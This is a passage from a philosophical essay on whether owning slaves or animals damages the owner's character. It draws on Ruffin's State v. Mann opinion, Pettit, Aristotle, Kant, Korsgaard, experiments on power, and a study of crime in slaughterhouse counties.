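Ruffin said that he felt the harshness of his conclusion "as deeply as any man can", and that in private everybody must reject it as a moral principle. He was one of the largest planters in two counties and enslaved many people, according to NCpedia, an encyclopedia of North Carolina. Historians have found that he also had a share in a slave-trading business in the 1820s. According to NCpedia's *State v. John Mann*, one commentator gloated that Ruffin had admitted slavery was wrong and defended it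 anyway. The novelist Harriet Beecher Stowe showed some respect for his candour.

If Ruffin meant what he said, owning people had not stopped him from seeing what was wrong with it, so he is a counterexample to the strongest version of the perception claim. His case fits the constitutive claim better. He could have used the jury's verdict and earlier decisions to uphold the conviction, but he chose to extend the master's power to a man who did not own the woman he had shot.

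### The right to sell

An owner who can sell a being can put a price on it, and thinking about that price leads people to compare the being with what else the money could buy. A planter who thinks of his enslaved cook mainly as a sum of money may come to see her as interchangeable with any other cook at that price. This resembles the form of dehumanisation in which people are seen as machines.

The right to sell also lets an owner end a relationship whenever he likes. A father who quarrels with his son has a reason to apologise, because they will keep seeing each other. A slaveholder could sell a man who answered back instead of learning to be patient with him. He could also get his way by threatening to sell someone's child, as Calder does in the invented example. An employer or a sergeant has no such power over a subordinate's family.

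Catholic moralists accepted slavery in principle but objected to some sales of slaves. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Ethical Aspect of Slavery* (1912), they held that an owner did wrong if he separated a husband from his wife or a mother from her young children by sale, or sold a worn-out slave to someone likely to be cruel. They thought a man could lawfully buy another man's labour for life but could not treat him as a mere article of commerce. It is hard to see how an owner could maintain that distinction at an auction.

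But the right to sell can also protect the being. A man who has come to hate his dog can pass it on to someone who likes it, which may be better for both him and the dog. Many dog owners have never thought about how much their dog would sell for. Employers can discard people too, and may do so more readily than slaveholders because they didn't pay to acquire them. Cruelty also doesn't require the right to sell, since Mann had no such right over Lydia when he shot her.

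The right to sell therefore isn't necessary for brutality, though it might still make some owners worse. A good test would compare owners who could sell with owners who could not. Colonial Virginia had both, because the law allowed families to tie slaves to an inherited estate. Heirs of such estates had the same daily power over slaves as their neighbours but less freedom to sell them. If the right to sell causes much of owners' brutality, we would expect these heirs to have been gentler.

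### The owner's money

Ruffin called the private interest of the owner an "all-powerful motive" for treating slaves well. ANCHOR reports that slaveholders disliked hiring people out because they feared that a hirer, who had no stake in a slave's future health, would neglect or injure her. Mann, who had Lydia for one year, confirmed their fears. This is a good point against the local claim, since owners can have a reason to behave better than other people with the same power.

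An owner's financial interest in a being protects it only from harm that lowers its value. Ruffin's judgment left Jones free to claim money from Mann for any permanent loss in Lydia's value, but not for her pain. The owner's interest is also weakest when a being is old, sick or cheap, which is when it most needs that protection. A farmer will call a vet for a good dairy cow, but the visit would cost more than a single broiler chicken is worth.

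A financial incentive can lead an owner to behave well without making him kind. If he feeds his slaves properly only because hungry people pick less cotton, he has no reason to feed them once they can't pick any. He may never notice this about himself, because for years he feeds them just as he would if he cared about them.

An owner's investment also makes it expensive for him to change his mind. An employer who decides that he has been exploiting his workers can raise their wages, but a planter who decides that slavery is wrong has to give up much of his fortune, as Robert Carter did. This gives the planter a motive to believe that the people he owns feel less than he does, and a livestock farmer has a similar motive to doubt that pigs feel much. People with ordinary authority over others have such motives too, but they seldom have as much money at stake.

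Gary Francione, an American law professor, argued in *Animals, Property, and the Law* (1995) that property distorts the law in much the same way. Laws against cruelty usually forbid "unnecessary" suffering, so a court has to weigh an animal's interest in avoiding pain against its owner's interest in using it. Francione thought the animal would nearly always lose, because the owner has property rights and the animal is the property. Courts accept farming or experimentation as legitimate and ask only whether the animal suffered more than that use required. They also tend to accept whatever is normal in the industry, because they assume owners don't damage their own assets without a reason. For example, a rancher can legally burn a calf with a hot iron to brand it, but burning it the same way for fun is a crime.

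Francione argues that welfare laws mainly forbid suffering that nobody profits from. Although he was writing about law, his argument suggests how ownership could affect an owner's character. A rancher who has always heard that cruelty means causing pointless suffering may sincerely believe that nothing he does for money could be cruel.

The political theorist Robert Garner has replied that animals' status as property does not settle how much protection they get. Legislatures can restrict owners as much as they like without ending their ownership. British law treats mink as property, but Parliament banned fur farming in 2000, which ended a profitable use and not just a wasteful one. Animals without owners can also be poorly protected, as wild rats are when people poison them. Garner is right that animals can be property and still be strongly protected. But Francione may still be right about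 what usually happens, because anyone who wants to restrict an owner has to make the case for it, and the owner can carry on until they succeed.

### The kindly master

Some masters might escape all these effects. The medieval philosopher Maimonides, for example, praised masters who fed their slaves before eating their own meals. Would a master like that have any vice?

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit used the example of a kindly master to argue against defining freedom as the absence of interference. On that definition, a slave whose master never interferes with her is free. Pettit thought this plainly wrong, because she does as she likes only with his permission. She has to watch his moods and stay on his good side in case he changes his mind. His kindness does not remove the domination, because it gives neither her nor anyone else a check on his power.

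But Pettit's argument is about the master's position, not his character. Elizabeth Jones was a minor when she owned Lydia, and nobody would call her a bad person just for that. Even a baby could have inherited fifty slaves. So the constitutive claim needs a further argument about what it means to be a willing owner.

Aristotle thought that mastery over slaves was different in kind from political rule over free people. *Is Natural Slavery Beneficial?* (Lockwood, 2007) explains that he was disagreeing with the Socratic idea that ruling is one skill, whoever the subjects are. In his view, free people can share a good with their ruler, which makes justice and friendship possible between them, while a master rules for his own benefit, as a tyrant does. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls a slave a tool with a soul, and says that a master can have neither justice nor friendship with him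 insofar as he is a slave.

In the *Politics*, Aristotle says that slavery can benefit both master and slave and that a kind of friendship can exist between them. Many scholars have called this a contradiction. Lockwood argues that Aristotle is consistent because he regarded a slave as part of the master, like a detached limb. On this reading, master and slave have the *same* benefit, as a body and its hand do, rather than the *common* benefit that two people with separate lives can have.

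This describes the kindly master rather well. He can be fond of a slave and nurse her through a fever, yet still see her welfare as one of his own concerns and not as something she has a right to demand of him. Aristotle didn't consider this a vice, because he believed some people were slaves by nature. If we reject that belief, the master is badly wrong about another person and arranges her whole life around the mistake.

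In the philosopher Eugene Garver's reading of Aristotle, the despotic mindset is a permanent political problem because the desire to dominate other people comes from the same part of the soul as the desire for friendship and for give and take between citizens. If so, affection like that of Harriet Jacobs's first mistress is poor evidence that an owner has no desire to dominate.

The best argument for the constitutive claim starts from what a willing owner prefers. If he could free a woman he owns without undue hardship but doesn't want to, he prefers her life to remain at his disposal. This preference lasts for years and governs how he acts towards her in the most important matter between them, even if he never hits her. Someone who cared properly about her would not have this preference, so it is a serious flaw in his moral character.

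A defender of the kindly master could say that he keeps a woman enslaved for her own good. In Virginia after 1806, for example, most newly freed people had to leave the state within a year, and some would have had to leave their families behind. This defence is fair if he would free her when she asked, or as soon as it was safe. But he would then be more like a guardian with legal title to her than a willing owner in the relevant sense.

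Another defence of the master is that he has never heard anyone question slavery. This makes him less to blame, but it doesn't show that he has no vice. We consider racial contempt a flaw even in someone who learned it at four from everyone he knew. Similarly, a master can have a vice that he is not much to blame for, and this seems true of many kindly owners in the ancient world.

Parents are a harder case because they also willingly hold great power over their children. But Ruffin distinguished a parent's authority, which is for the child's happiness, from a slaveholder's, which is for his own profit. A parent who wanted her son to stay helpless so that she could live off his work would have something like the master's vice, even though she didn't own him. Aristotle made a similar criticism of Persian fathers, who he thought treated their sons as slaves.

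Catholic writers would have challenged the argument differently, because they distinguished slavery in theory from slavery in practice. The Catholic Encyclopedia quotes the theologian de Lugo, who reasoned that if a man may justly agree to serve a master for a year in return for some reward, he may also agree to serve for life. Cardinal Gerdil added that the master would have a right only to services that one man may justly perform for another, not the power that men have over cattle, and would have to treat the slave humanely.

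A master who wanted nothing more than this would be something like an employer with a very long contract, and it is hard to say what his vice would be. But de Lugo's argument needs a slave who agreed to the terms, and most slaves never did. The encyclopedia admits that owning someone merely because his mother was a slave would be difficult to justify. It also says that in practice masters seldom restrained themselves enough, and that their power tended to make them arrogant, proud and tyrannical, until they treated slaves as having no rights. Its only evidence for this is a general appeal to history, though its author had no wish to condemn slavery in principle.

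The argument gives a narrower result for animals. A pet dog has no independent life to go back to, so its owner isn't denying it one by keeping it. If she mostly acts for the dog's good, she resembles Ruffin's parent more than his slaveholder, so the constitutive claim doesn't have to condemn everybody who happily owns a dog. A farmer who fattens pigs for slaughter rules them for his own benefit, which is closer to mastery. Whether this is a vice depends on how much a pig's life matters, and nothing in Pettit or Aristotle can settle that.

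### Experiments on power

Psychologists can randomly assign people to have power over others, though not to own slaves. Random assignment removes the selection effect that makes historical evidence hard to interpret.

David Kipnis published an early and influential experiment of this kind in 1972. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) describes how 28 business students supervised workers on a simulated job. Half of the students had formal powers, such as giving raises, docking pay and transferring people, while the other half could only persuade. The workers were fictitious, and Kipnis had fixed their output in advance, so both groups had equally good workers.

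The supervisors with formal powers tried to influence their workers 198 times and relied on persuasion in only 32 of those attempts, or 16%. The other supervisors used persuasion every time because they had no other means. Afterwards, those with formal powers rated their workers' ability and value lower, and the more often a supervisor had tried to influence his workers, the less he thought they were worth. Supervisors without formal powers were almost three times as likely to say that the workers made an effort because they wanted to, while those with formal powers were more likely to credit something external, such as pay. When Kipnis asked whether they would like to meet a worker for a coffee or a coke, 79% of the supervisors without formal powers said yes, against 35% of those with them, or about eleven people against five if the groups were equal in size.

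These results suggest one way command could change how an owner sees the people he commands. A boss who gets work by giving orders never finds out whether people would have done it willingly, so he credits himself or their wages. Ruffin wanted slaves who had no will of their own, and a master who relied on the whip for long enough might conclude that his slaves had none.

But Kipnis's experiment had only fourteen people in each group, all of them business students. MacLellan cites research in which MBA students scored higher than working managers on a test of how manipulative people are. He found no published replication of the experiment, and none of the experts he asked knew of one. His own pilot study covered only 28 attempts at leadership. Students without formal powers used power in one of their twelve attempts, and students with formal powers in one of their sixteen. He saw no clear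 difference in how the two groups rated their workers. This is far too little data to refute Kipnis, but it doesn't support him either.

Some later experiments found that power had good effects. MacLellan describes one by Overbeck and Park (2001), in which people playing a professor remembered more about an exchange of emails than people playing a student. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001) asked people to divide work between themselves and absent partners. Those who thought of relationships as exchanges gave their partners more of the work, while those who felt responsible for other people's welfare took on more themselves. The second result fits the suspicion that power often lets people do what they were already inclined to do. If so, a kind person who becomes an owner might stay kind.

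Gwinn, Judd and Park (2013) tested dehumanisation directly. They randomly assigned people to roles with more or less power, and those with more power attributed fewer uniquely human traits to their subordinates than their subordinates attributed to them. In Haslam's terms, this is the animal form of dehumanisation. The finding gives some support to the local claim but little to the perception claim, because this form of dehumanisation doesn't involve denying that someone feels pain.

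Joris Lammers and Diederik Stapel reported in 2011 that power made people dehumanise others more, and argued that this helps the powerful make decisions that cause suffering. Stapel invented data on a large scale, so his papers need checking. According to the University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012), an inquiry established fraud in 55 of his publications. Its list of his papers includes the one on dehumanisation but does not mark it as fraudulent. *Retraction of "The Secret Life of Emotions"*, in the journal Psychological Science, reported that the investigators had found no evidence of fraud in three other papers by Lammers and Stapel. We can therefore count the 2011 paper as evidence, but the lack of a fraud finding does not mean that other laboratories have reproduced its result.

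Lammers, Stoker and Stapel (2009), one of the three cleared papers, separated social power, which is influence over other people, from personal power, which is freedom from other people's influence. A planter had both. His overseer had plenty of social power but less personal power, because he answered to the planter. In an experiment with 113 people, personal power increased stereotyping and social power reduced it. If that is right, ownership may damage an owner's character less through giving orders than through not having to answer to anyone.

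Mayiwar and Lai's *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* (2019) repeated the experiment with 295 people. Social power again produced less stereotyping than personal power, but the effects were much smaller than in the original, and neither group differed significantly from people given no power. The replication also failed to reproduce the original finding that both kinds of power make people readier to pursue what they want.

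*Social and Personal Power*, an invited reply from Lammers's side, argued that the new results largely supported the old ones, since the two kinds of power had still produced different levels of stereotyping. It attributed the weaker effects to an unreliable measure of stereotyping, and the missing effect to a change in the instructions. Both explanations are reasonable, but an unreliable measure would also weaken the original result if the first study depended on it. For now, this is weak support for the idea that unaccountability causes the harm.

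Another paper, *Power corrupts, but control doesn't*, points the other way. It attributes the antisocial effects of high positions to control over other people, not to control over one's own life. The two papers measured different things, one stereotyping and the other aggression and exploitation. But if control over others is the main problem, an overseer should become about as bad as an owner, and ownership would add little.

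The power studied in experiments is very different from owning someone. Many experiments only ask people to remember a time when they had power, and in several later tests this didn't make them feel more powerful. Experiments that give people real tasks usually last about an hour. One unusually long field experiment, which its researchers describe on an LSE blog, followed 108 managers for ten workdays. Sophia Auld changed over months or years, and a planter could own people for half a century.

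The participants also know that an experimenter is watching them, so the experiments only imitate power without accountability. Participants can't sell their subordinates, who can usually go home, and they have no investment to lose by thinking well of them. The experiments also don't measure lasting dispositions. A student who gives a fictitious worker a low rating may still treat his flatmates fairly.

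## The argument that cruelty to animals breeds cruelty to people

Anyone who thinks ownership does lasting damage to character has to explain how repeated acts become dispositions, because power can change how a student behaves during an hour in a laboratory without changing his character. Aristotle gave the most influential explanation, and later moralists used similar reasoning to warn that people who are cruel to animals become cruel to other people.

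The warning applies to anyone who is cruel to animals, including a boy who tortures a stray dog, but not to a farmer who owns two hundred cows and never torments one. Still, owners have more chances to be cruel than other people, and the law usually gives them more latitude. If the warning is right, an owner who is cruel to his animals also becomes more dangerous to people, which is a version of the carry-over claim.

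### How acts become character

In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that nobody is born with moral virtues. A stone falls by nature, and throwing it into the air repeatedly cannot train it to rise. People can learn to act against their first inclinations, so their virtues must come from habit. They acquire virtues by practising, as builders and musicians acquire skills. People become brave by repeatedly standing their ground when they are frightened, and cowardly by repeatedly running away.

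Aristotle thought that practice changes what people feel as well as what they do. A boy whose parents make him feed his rabbit every morning does the right thing, but he isn't kind until it would upset him to find the rabbit hungry.

Aristotle observed that playing the lyre makes both good and bad players, depending on how they play. By the same reasoning, keeping animals could make some owners gentler and others more callous. Aristotle didn't draw this conclusion himself, and he thought there could be no friendship or justice towards a horse or an ox.

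### Aquinas, Locke and Hogarth

Thomas Aquinas thought that killing an animal did it no injustice. In the *Summa contra Gentiles* (*Of God and His Creatures* in one English translation), he argued that only beings with intellect control their own acts, and that everything else exists for their use. He compared animals with slaves, saying that a government provides for free people for their own sake but for slaves only so that the free can use them. He held that every creature without intellect is "naturally subject to slavery".

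This left Aquinas with some awkward passages in the Bible to explain, such as the rule against taking a mother bird together with her young. He suggested that God wanted to stop people from practising cruelty on animals and then turning it on humans. He also suggested that harming an animal may cost somebody money, or that the rule has a hidden meaning. None of these explanations depends on the bird's own welfare.

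Aquinas also thought that kindness to animals could make people kinder to each other. An article on the Catholic site New Advent cites his remark in the *Summa Theologica* that God recommended such kindness in order to dispose people to pity. He reasoned that pity is a response to suffering, and since animals suffer, a man who practises pity on them becomes readier to feel it for people. Judith Barad complains that animal rights writers present only the harsh side of Aquinas, who ranked animals above plants in the order of being. Her complaint is fair, but it doesn't change his reason for forbidding cruelty.

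John Locke applied the argument to children in *Some Thoughts Concerning Education* (1693). He had often noticed that children who got possession of a young bird or a butterfly tormented it and seemed to enjoy doing so. He warned that tormenting and killing animals would "by degrees, harden their minds even towards men". He also pointed out that the English kept butchers off juries in capital cases, though this shows only that people believed butchers were hard-hearted.

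Locke thought children learned cruelty rather than being born with it. He said adults taught them to hit things and laugh, and history books taught them to admire conquerors, who were mostly "the great butchers of mankind". This makes his warning that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people harder to test. A boy who tortures cats and later beats his wife may have learned both from his father, in which case torturing cats didn't cause him to beat his wife.

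Locke's remedy involved ownership. He praised a mother who let her daughters have dogs, squirrels and birds but insisted that they look after the animals well. If they neglected a pet, she scolded them and often took it away. Locke traced nearly all injustice to the desire to have one's own way and the desire to have things of one's own, to dispose of as one pleased. Yet he believed that owning a squirrel could teach a girl to be kind if she had to answer to someone for how she treated it. This agrees with what Douglass and others said about slaveholders, who had to answer to almost nobody.

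William Hogarth turned the argument into a story in four prints, which Princeton University's *The Four Stages of Cruelty* (2008) dates to 1 February 1751. In the first, a boy called Tom Nero tortures a dog. In the second, he is a coachman whose exhausted horse has fallen and broken its leg. ENS Lyon's *William Hogarth* describes four lawyers, who had each paid threepence towards the fare, creeping out of the overturned carriage. In the third, Nero has murdered his pregnant lover. In the last, surgeons cut up his body after his execution.

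Hogarth wanted to reduce the cruelty to animals that he saw in London's streets. According to the Royal Academy's *William Hogarth (1697 - 1764)*, he made the prints less refined than his usual work and sold them more cheaply to reach a popular audience. DRZE, a German reference centre for ethics, calls the reasoning behind the prints the brutalisation argument. Its *Brutalisation Argument* says this reasoning was the basis of early animal protection laws.

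But Hogarth invented Nero, so Nero's career isn't evidence. Even within the story, other boys in the first print are torturing animals, and Hogarth doesn't tell us that they became murderers. Nero also wears the badge of St Giles, a very poor parish, and a poor boy whom nobody looked after might have turned violent without ever hurting an animal.

### Kant's argument

Immanuel Kant gave the argument its most careful form. *Fellow Creatures* (Korsgaard, 2004) collects his rules for treating animals, which were strict for his time. He thought we may kill animals, but only quickly and painlessly, and never for sport. We may make them work, but not beyond their strength. We may not perform painful experiments on them merely out of curiosity when we could reach the same end another way. In his view, an owner should be grateful to an old horse or dog and treat it like a member of the household.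 Kant sometimes told his students how the philosopher Leibniz carefully returned a worm to its leaf after studying it.

But Kant didn't think we owe any of this to the animals. He classed them as things, with value only as means to somebody's ends. He seems to describe the first owner of animals in an essay on the beginnings of human history. In it, the first man tells a sheep that nature gave it its pelt for his use, not its own. From then on, Kant wrote, man no longer saw animals as fellow creatures.

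On Kant's view, when I have a duty to you, your will constrains mine. Only a rational being can constrain me in this way, because only a rational being can take part in making moral laws. A dog can't take part, so a man who feels that he owes his dog something has confused a duty *about* the dog, which philosophers call an indirect duty, with a duty *to* it.

*Kant on Our Duty to Animals* (2018) quotes Kant's best-known example, from the *Lectures on Ethics*, of a man who has his dog shot because it can no longer earn him a living. Kant said the man does the dog no wrong, but damages "the kindly and humane qualities in himself", which he needs for his duties to people. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant wrote that cruelty to animals dulls our sympathy for their suffering, and so gradually weakens a natural disposition that is very useful to morality in our relations with other people.

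We can set out the argument in three premises and a conclusion:

1. How we treat animals exercises or dulls feelings, above all sympathy, that also serve us in dealing with people.
2. People who have dulled these feelings treat other people worse.
3. We owe it to ourselves, or to other people, not to dull them.
4. So we ought not to be cruel to animals, even though we owe them nothing.

The argument doesn't require the animal to be sentient, as long as our treatment of it trains feelings that we need in dealing with people. Kant said something similar about things that can't feel. He thought that loving beautiful plants, for instance, might dispose us to love people for their own sakes. Guyer (1991), in *Kant on Duties Regarding Nature*, also quotes him telling students not to destroy things that a neighbour could still use. Some writers have since extended the argument about animals to robots.

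### Why the habit should spread

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked why cruelty to animals should lead to cruelty to people. He reasoned that if it is all right to do anything to an animal, someone who keeps in mind the line between animals and people has no reason to start treating people worse. He asked whether butchers commit more murders than other people who have knives around. He also pointed out that enjoying hitting a baseball doesn't make anyone more likely to hit a person's head.

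In a related criticism, the dissertation *Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics* (2004) argues that if Kant believed the analogy between animals and people was mistaken, he should have told us to stop making it. A man who had learned that a dog was only a thing could then shoot it without damaging his character.

This would work if people's sympathy followed their moral theories, but it usually doesn't. We wince when an actor pretends to break his arm, even though we know nobody is hurt. A baseball doesn't yelp or limp, so hitting one doesn't teach a batter to ignore anything. Someone who wants to go on beating a dog has to get used to sounds and movements much like those of a person in pain. If he learns to feel nothing at them, he might come to feel less when a child cries. Aquinas's explanation of pity allows for this, because it depends on the suffering that animals and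 people share, not on their having the same moral status.

People can get used to signs of suffering in one setting without ignoring them elsewhere. Surgeons cut into patients every week and don't generally become violent at home, perhaps because they are trying to help. If so, exposure to blood and pain isn't enough to make people cruel, and the attitude behind the act matters more. Locke's warning was strongest about people who *delight* in suffering. It is more plausible that their cruelty would spread from animals to people, but the evidence is also harder to interpret, since a child who enjoys hurting kittens may already have been unusually callous.

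Nozick's question also raises a problem for Kant's defenders. The simplest explanation of why cruelty to a dog would make someone crueler to people is that both kinds of cruelty involve ignoring suffering that matters. But if the dog's suffering matters, we can explain why the cruelty is wrong without appealing to its effect on people. Kant can avoid this conclusion only by taking the consistent but implausible position that animal suffering resembles human suffering closely enough to affect our feelings, but not in any way that matters morally.

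Kant's second premise causes him a different problem. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he described a man whose sorrows have extinguished his sympathy, but who still helps others out of duty. Kant thought this help had a moral worth that help from natural kindness lacked. So someone with very little sympathy can treat people well, at least if he has a strong sense of duty. Kant could fairly reply that most of us need sympathy for when our sense of duty fails.

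Korsgaard reads Kant as treating sympathy as something like a taste for helping that happens to coincide with duty. But like Aristotle, she thinks feelings such as sympathy can let us perceive reasons for acting. If she is right, a cruel owner who has dulled his sympathy has lost part of his ability to see when something is wrong, and he can't act from duty to relieve suffering he doesn't notice. This links the argument to the perception claim, which Kant's own account of feeling supports less well.

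### Doubts about general character

Gilbert Harman and John Doris would accept that cruelty can become a habit but doubt that the habit extends to other kinds of situation. Harman argued in 1999 that psychologists had found little evidence for character traits of the sort moral philosophers describe. Doris argued in *Lack of Character* (2002) that people's dispositions are real but mostly tied to particular kinds of situation. Someone who is brave in a storm at sea, for example, may not be brave at the dentist.

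They often cite an experiment that John Darley and Daniel Batson published in 1973. Students training for the ministry walked past a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk. Of those who had time to spare, 63% offered him help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. Much earlier, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May had tested thousands of schoolchildren and found that cheating in one situation was a poor predictor of whether the same child would cheat or steal in another.

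If character is as local as this, a coachman who beats his horse may only have acquired a habit of beating horses, and his children would be no worse off. That would support the local claim about owners but undermine the carry-over claim. It would also explain how Galen's friend from Crete could be good company and still beat his servants.

Some defenders of virtue reply that Aristotle thought genuine virtue was rare, so we shouldn't be surprised when ordinary people behave inconsistently. This doesn't help Kant or Locke, whose warning was about ordinary people. A better reply is that single acts are bad measures of character, just as one answer in a maths exam is a much worse measure of a student's ability than the whole exam. Someone's average kindness over many months may be fairly stable even if we can't predict what he will do on a day when he is late, and the argument from cruelty to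 animals needs only a difference in that average.

I think Doris's own view suggests a limit on how far the habit can spread. It should spread most easily between similar situations. Shouting at a dog is quite like shouting at a toddler, since both are small, dependent and unable to argue.

Shooting a pheasant from fifty yards away is not much like anything people do to their families. If cruelty to animals carries over to people, we should expect it to affect children, servants and invalids before it affects colleagues.

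### The wrong reason

Camenzind (2021) explains in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn* that Kant's lectures present the duty not to dull our feelings as one we owe to other people, while his later *Metaphysics of Morals* presents it as one we owe to ourselves. Under the later version, a man must not torture his own animal even if no other person will ever suffer for it. Camenzind concludes that the common objection that Kant's psychology is dubious applies only to the lectures.

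That seems only half right. The later version doesn't require the man to go on to hurt anybody, but it still depends on the psychological claim that cruelty dulls his sympathy. A man who never had any sympathy can't dull it, so Kant seems to have no objection to his torturing dogs. The general problem, according to Metapsychology's review of Korsgaard's later book *Fellow Creatures*, is that if mistreating animals doesn't deform our characters, we may do as we wish. If beating a dog made a man calmer with his children, Kant's argument might even recommend it.

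Many philosophers think Kant objected to cruelty to animals for the wrong reason. *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2014) quotes Arthur Schopenhauer, who said that treating animals as mere things outraged genuine morality. Tom Regan objected that if our duties regarding animals are only indirect, a man who kicks your dog wrongs you and not the dog, much as if he had broken your window. Regan thought the dog had rights of its own because, as *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals* (2014) quotes him, humans and animals are each "the experiencing subject of a life", with a welfare that matters to them however useful they are to others.

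Regan is right that kicking a dog is wrong because of what it does to the dog. But his objection doesn't show that kicking dogs leaves people's characters undamaged. A man who hits his wife may hurt his hand, even though that would be a terrible reason to tell him to stop.

Korsgaard has an objection that does concern character. According to Sebo's *Review of Fellow Creatures* (2019), she argues that someone who is kind to animals to improve himself treats them as means, and so doesn't improve in the relevant way, which would require treating others as ends. Kant's defenders could answer with Aristotle's point that the act often comes before the feeling. A man might start walking his old dog to make himself a better person and end up caring about the dog. But he would then have to stop believing, at least while he was with the dog, that only his own character was at stake.

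### Korsgaard's revision

Korsgaard keeps much of Kant's theory and argues that it gives us duties to the animals themselves. She accepts that animals can't make moral laws, but laws often protect those who had no part in making them, just as a law against murder protects a foreigner who can't vote. So the question is whether rational beings have reason to make laws that protect animals.

She thinks they do, because of what people value when they value themselves. We object to torture partly because it overrides our choices and partly because it hurts, as it would hurt a creature that made no rational choices at all. Other animals also experience and pursue what is good for them, and in that sense matter to themselves. When we treat our own good as important, we treat the good of such a creature as important, so we can't consistently stop at our own species.

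A critic could reply that we value only the animal side of *rational* beings. Korsgaard answers with a question that the philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested to her. If you were about to lose your reason, and could decide now whether someone would torture you afterwards, would the choice matter to you? Hardly anyone would say no. This is persuasive, though a critic could still say that he cares only because the victim would be him.

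Müller (2022), in *Korsgaard's Duties towards Animals*, argues that the duties Korsgaard describes are "towards" animals in name only. She doesn't reject Kant's idea that a duty to someone requires each party to be able to constrain the other, and a pig can't constrain a farmer. In Müller's view, she has greatly extended Kant's indirect duties and renamed them. But even if he is right about the label, Korsgaard, unlike Kant, bases kindness on the animal's own good.

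Her revision also changes what cruelty shows about the cruel person. A man who torments his dog ignores a creature whose good matters, so he has a fault even if he never harms a human being. We can therefore judge how he treats the animals he owns without claiming that his cruelty carries over to people. *Precis of Fellow Creatures* (Korsgaard, 2022) treats the indirect view as having two separable parts, one of which is that we owe it to ourselves to be kind to animals. Someone can reject that part and still believe that cruelty to animals makes people worse to each other.

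### A butcher who is gentle at home

Suppose Will Harker has been a butcher for twenty years. He buys live pigs, kicks them into the pen and doesn't much care whether the knife goes in cleanly. At home he is patient with his children and sits up at night with his sick mother.

Kant's argument requires that Harker feel less for others than he would if he had treated the pigs decently. Perhaps he is slower than he used to be to notice an apprentice's pain, or cares less about a stranger hurt in the street. The version in the lectures also requires that this loss of feeling make him more likely to treat people badly.

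Defenders of the argument can concede that Harker is a better father than most. He may have started out exceptionally kind, and love for his family may protect them from whatever the work has done to him. Defenders can also concede that he will never hit anybody, because a tendency has exceptions. But they can't insist that he must be secretly callous however well he behaves. If he notices distress as quickly as ever, feels it as much and treats everyone as well as he would in another trade, then the argument is wrong about him.

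Doris would expect Harker to have learned to switch off his sympathy in the slaughter yard and nowhere else. Kant's defenders might answer that a man who can switch it off for pigs could do the same for prisoners in a war. That is possible, but it needs evidence from somewhere other than his behaviour at home. Korsgaard can criticise him without settling that question, because she thinks he is failing the pigs themselves.

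Kant permitted quick, painless slaughter, so Harker would break none of his rules by killing his pigs that way. But Kant also mentioned that butchers were excluded from juries because people thought their trade made them used to death. If even humane killing hardens people, Kant's argument counts against the slaughter he permitted. If only cruelty does, it was unfair to exclude careful butchers from juries.

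### The prediction

The argument predicts more than a correlation between violence towards people and cruelty to animals, since a bad temper or a brutal childhood could cause both. If two groups of people are alike in temperament, upbringing and how they treat others, and only one group is repeatedly cruel to animals over several years, that group should come to feel less than the other at signs of human distress. It should also treat people worse on average, including people who have nothing to do with the animals. The gap should appear after the cruelty begins and grow as it continues, and loss of sympathy should explain the worse treatment. If the cruel group hardens only towards animals, the claim that cruelty carries over to people fails for cruelty of this kind, however wrong the cruelty was.

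## Whether harming animals for a living carries over to people

Slaughterhouses are an obvious place to test Kant's prediction that cruelty to animals dulls people's sympathy for each other, since some workers there kill hundreds of animals a day. Upton Sinclair had a cruder version of the idea in *The Jungle*, his 1905 novel about the Chicago stockyards. He suggested that men who cracked animals' heads all day got used to it and did the same to their friends and families at night.

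Slaughterhouse workers are a poor test of how owning animals affects character, because most of them don't own the animals they kill. Slaughter also isn't necessarily cruel, at least by Kant's standards. Killing, owning and abusing animals could therefore affect people in different ways.

### Crime in slaughterhouse counties

Fitzgerald, Kalof and Dietz (2009), in *Slaughterhouses and Increased Crime Rates*, tested Sinclair's idea on 581 rural counties in the United States. They used annual crime figures from 1994 to 2002 to see how crime in a county changed as employment in its slaughterhouses rose or fell. Comparing each county with itself removes the effect of fixed characteristics, such as its location. They also adjusted for unemployment, poverty, migration and the number of young men.

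They then did the same for five other industries, including steel forging, truck trailer manufacturing and industrial laundering. They chose these because the work is routine and badly paid, and often dangerous or done by immigrants, but involves no killing. If crime rose with slaughterhouse jobs but not with jobs in these industries, the killing might be responsible.

In their summary, Fitzgerald and colleagues say that slaughterhouse employment increased total arrests and arrests for violent crime, rape and other sex offences. Their detailed results are much less clear-cut. They report the change in crime per extra worker, which is tiny, so the table below converts it to the change for an average slaughterhouse with 175 workers. "No clear change" means the result was not statistically significant.

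| | 1994–1997 | 1994–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| All arrests | +8% | −11% |
| Arrests for violent crime | +4% | −10% |
| Arrests for aggravated assault | no clear change | −10% |
| Arrests for murder | no clear change | no clear change |
| Arrests for rape | no clear change | +6% |
| Arrests for other sex offences | no clear change | +4% |
| Arrests for offences against the family | no clear change | −6% |
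| Rapes reported to the police | no clear change | −11% |

The increases in total arrests and arrests for violent crime appear only in the first four years. Over the whole period, both fell as slaughterhouse employment rose. Arrests for rape and other sex offences rose over the whole period, and Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that violence against animals may spread to women and children, who also have less power. But reports of rape fell, which is odd if slaughterhouse workers were committing more rapes. Fewer victims may have gone to the police, or the police may have caught more of the men responsible.

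Fitzgerald and colleagues think the change after 1997 happened because the Census Bureau began counting custom slaughterhouses in 1998. These kill an animal for an owner who wants to eat it himself. The researchers think the roughly 500 tiny businesses this added to the figures diluted the effect of the big industrial plants. Dilution could explain why an increase disappeared, but it doesn't easily explain a significant decrease.

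The researchers also combined nine kinds of arrest into a single scale, which did rise over the whole period, by about 3% for an average slaughterhouse. None of the five comparison industries had a significant effect on it. But the scale includes forgery and vandalism, which have little to do with brutality. The researchers also used a different statistical method for it than for the results in the table, and we should be wary of the finding because its direction changes with the method.

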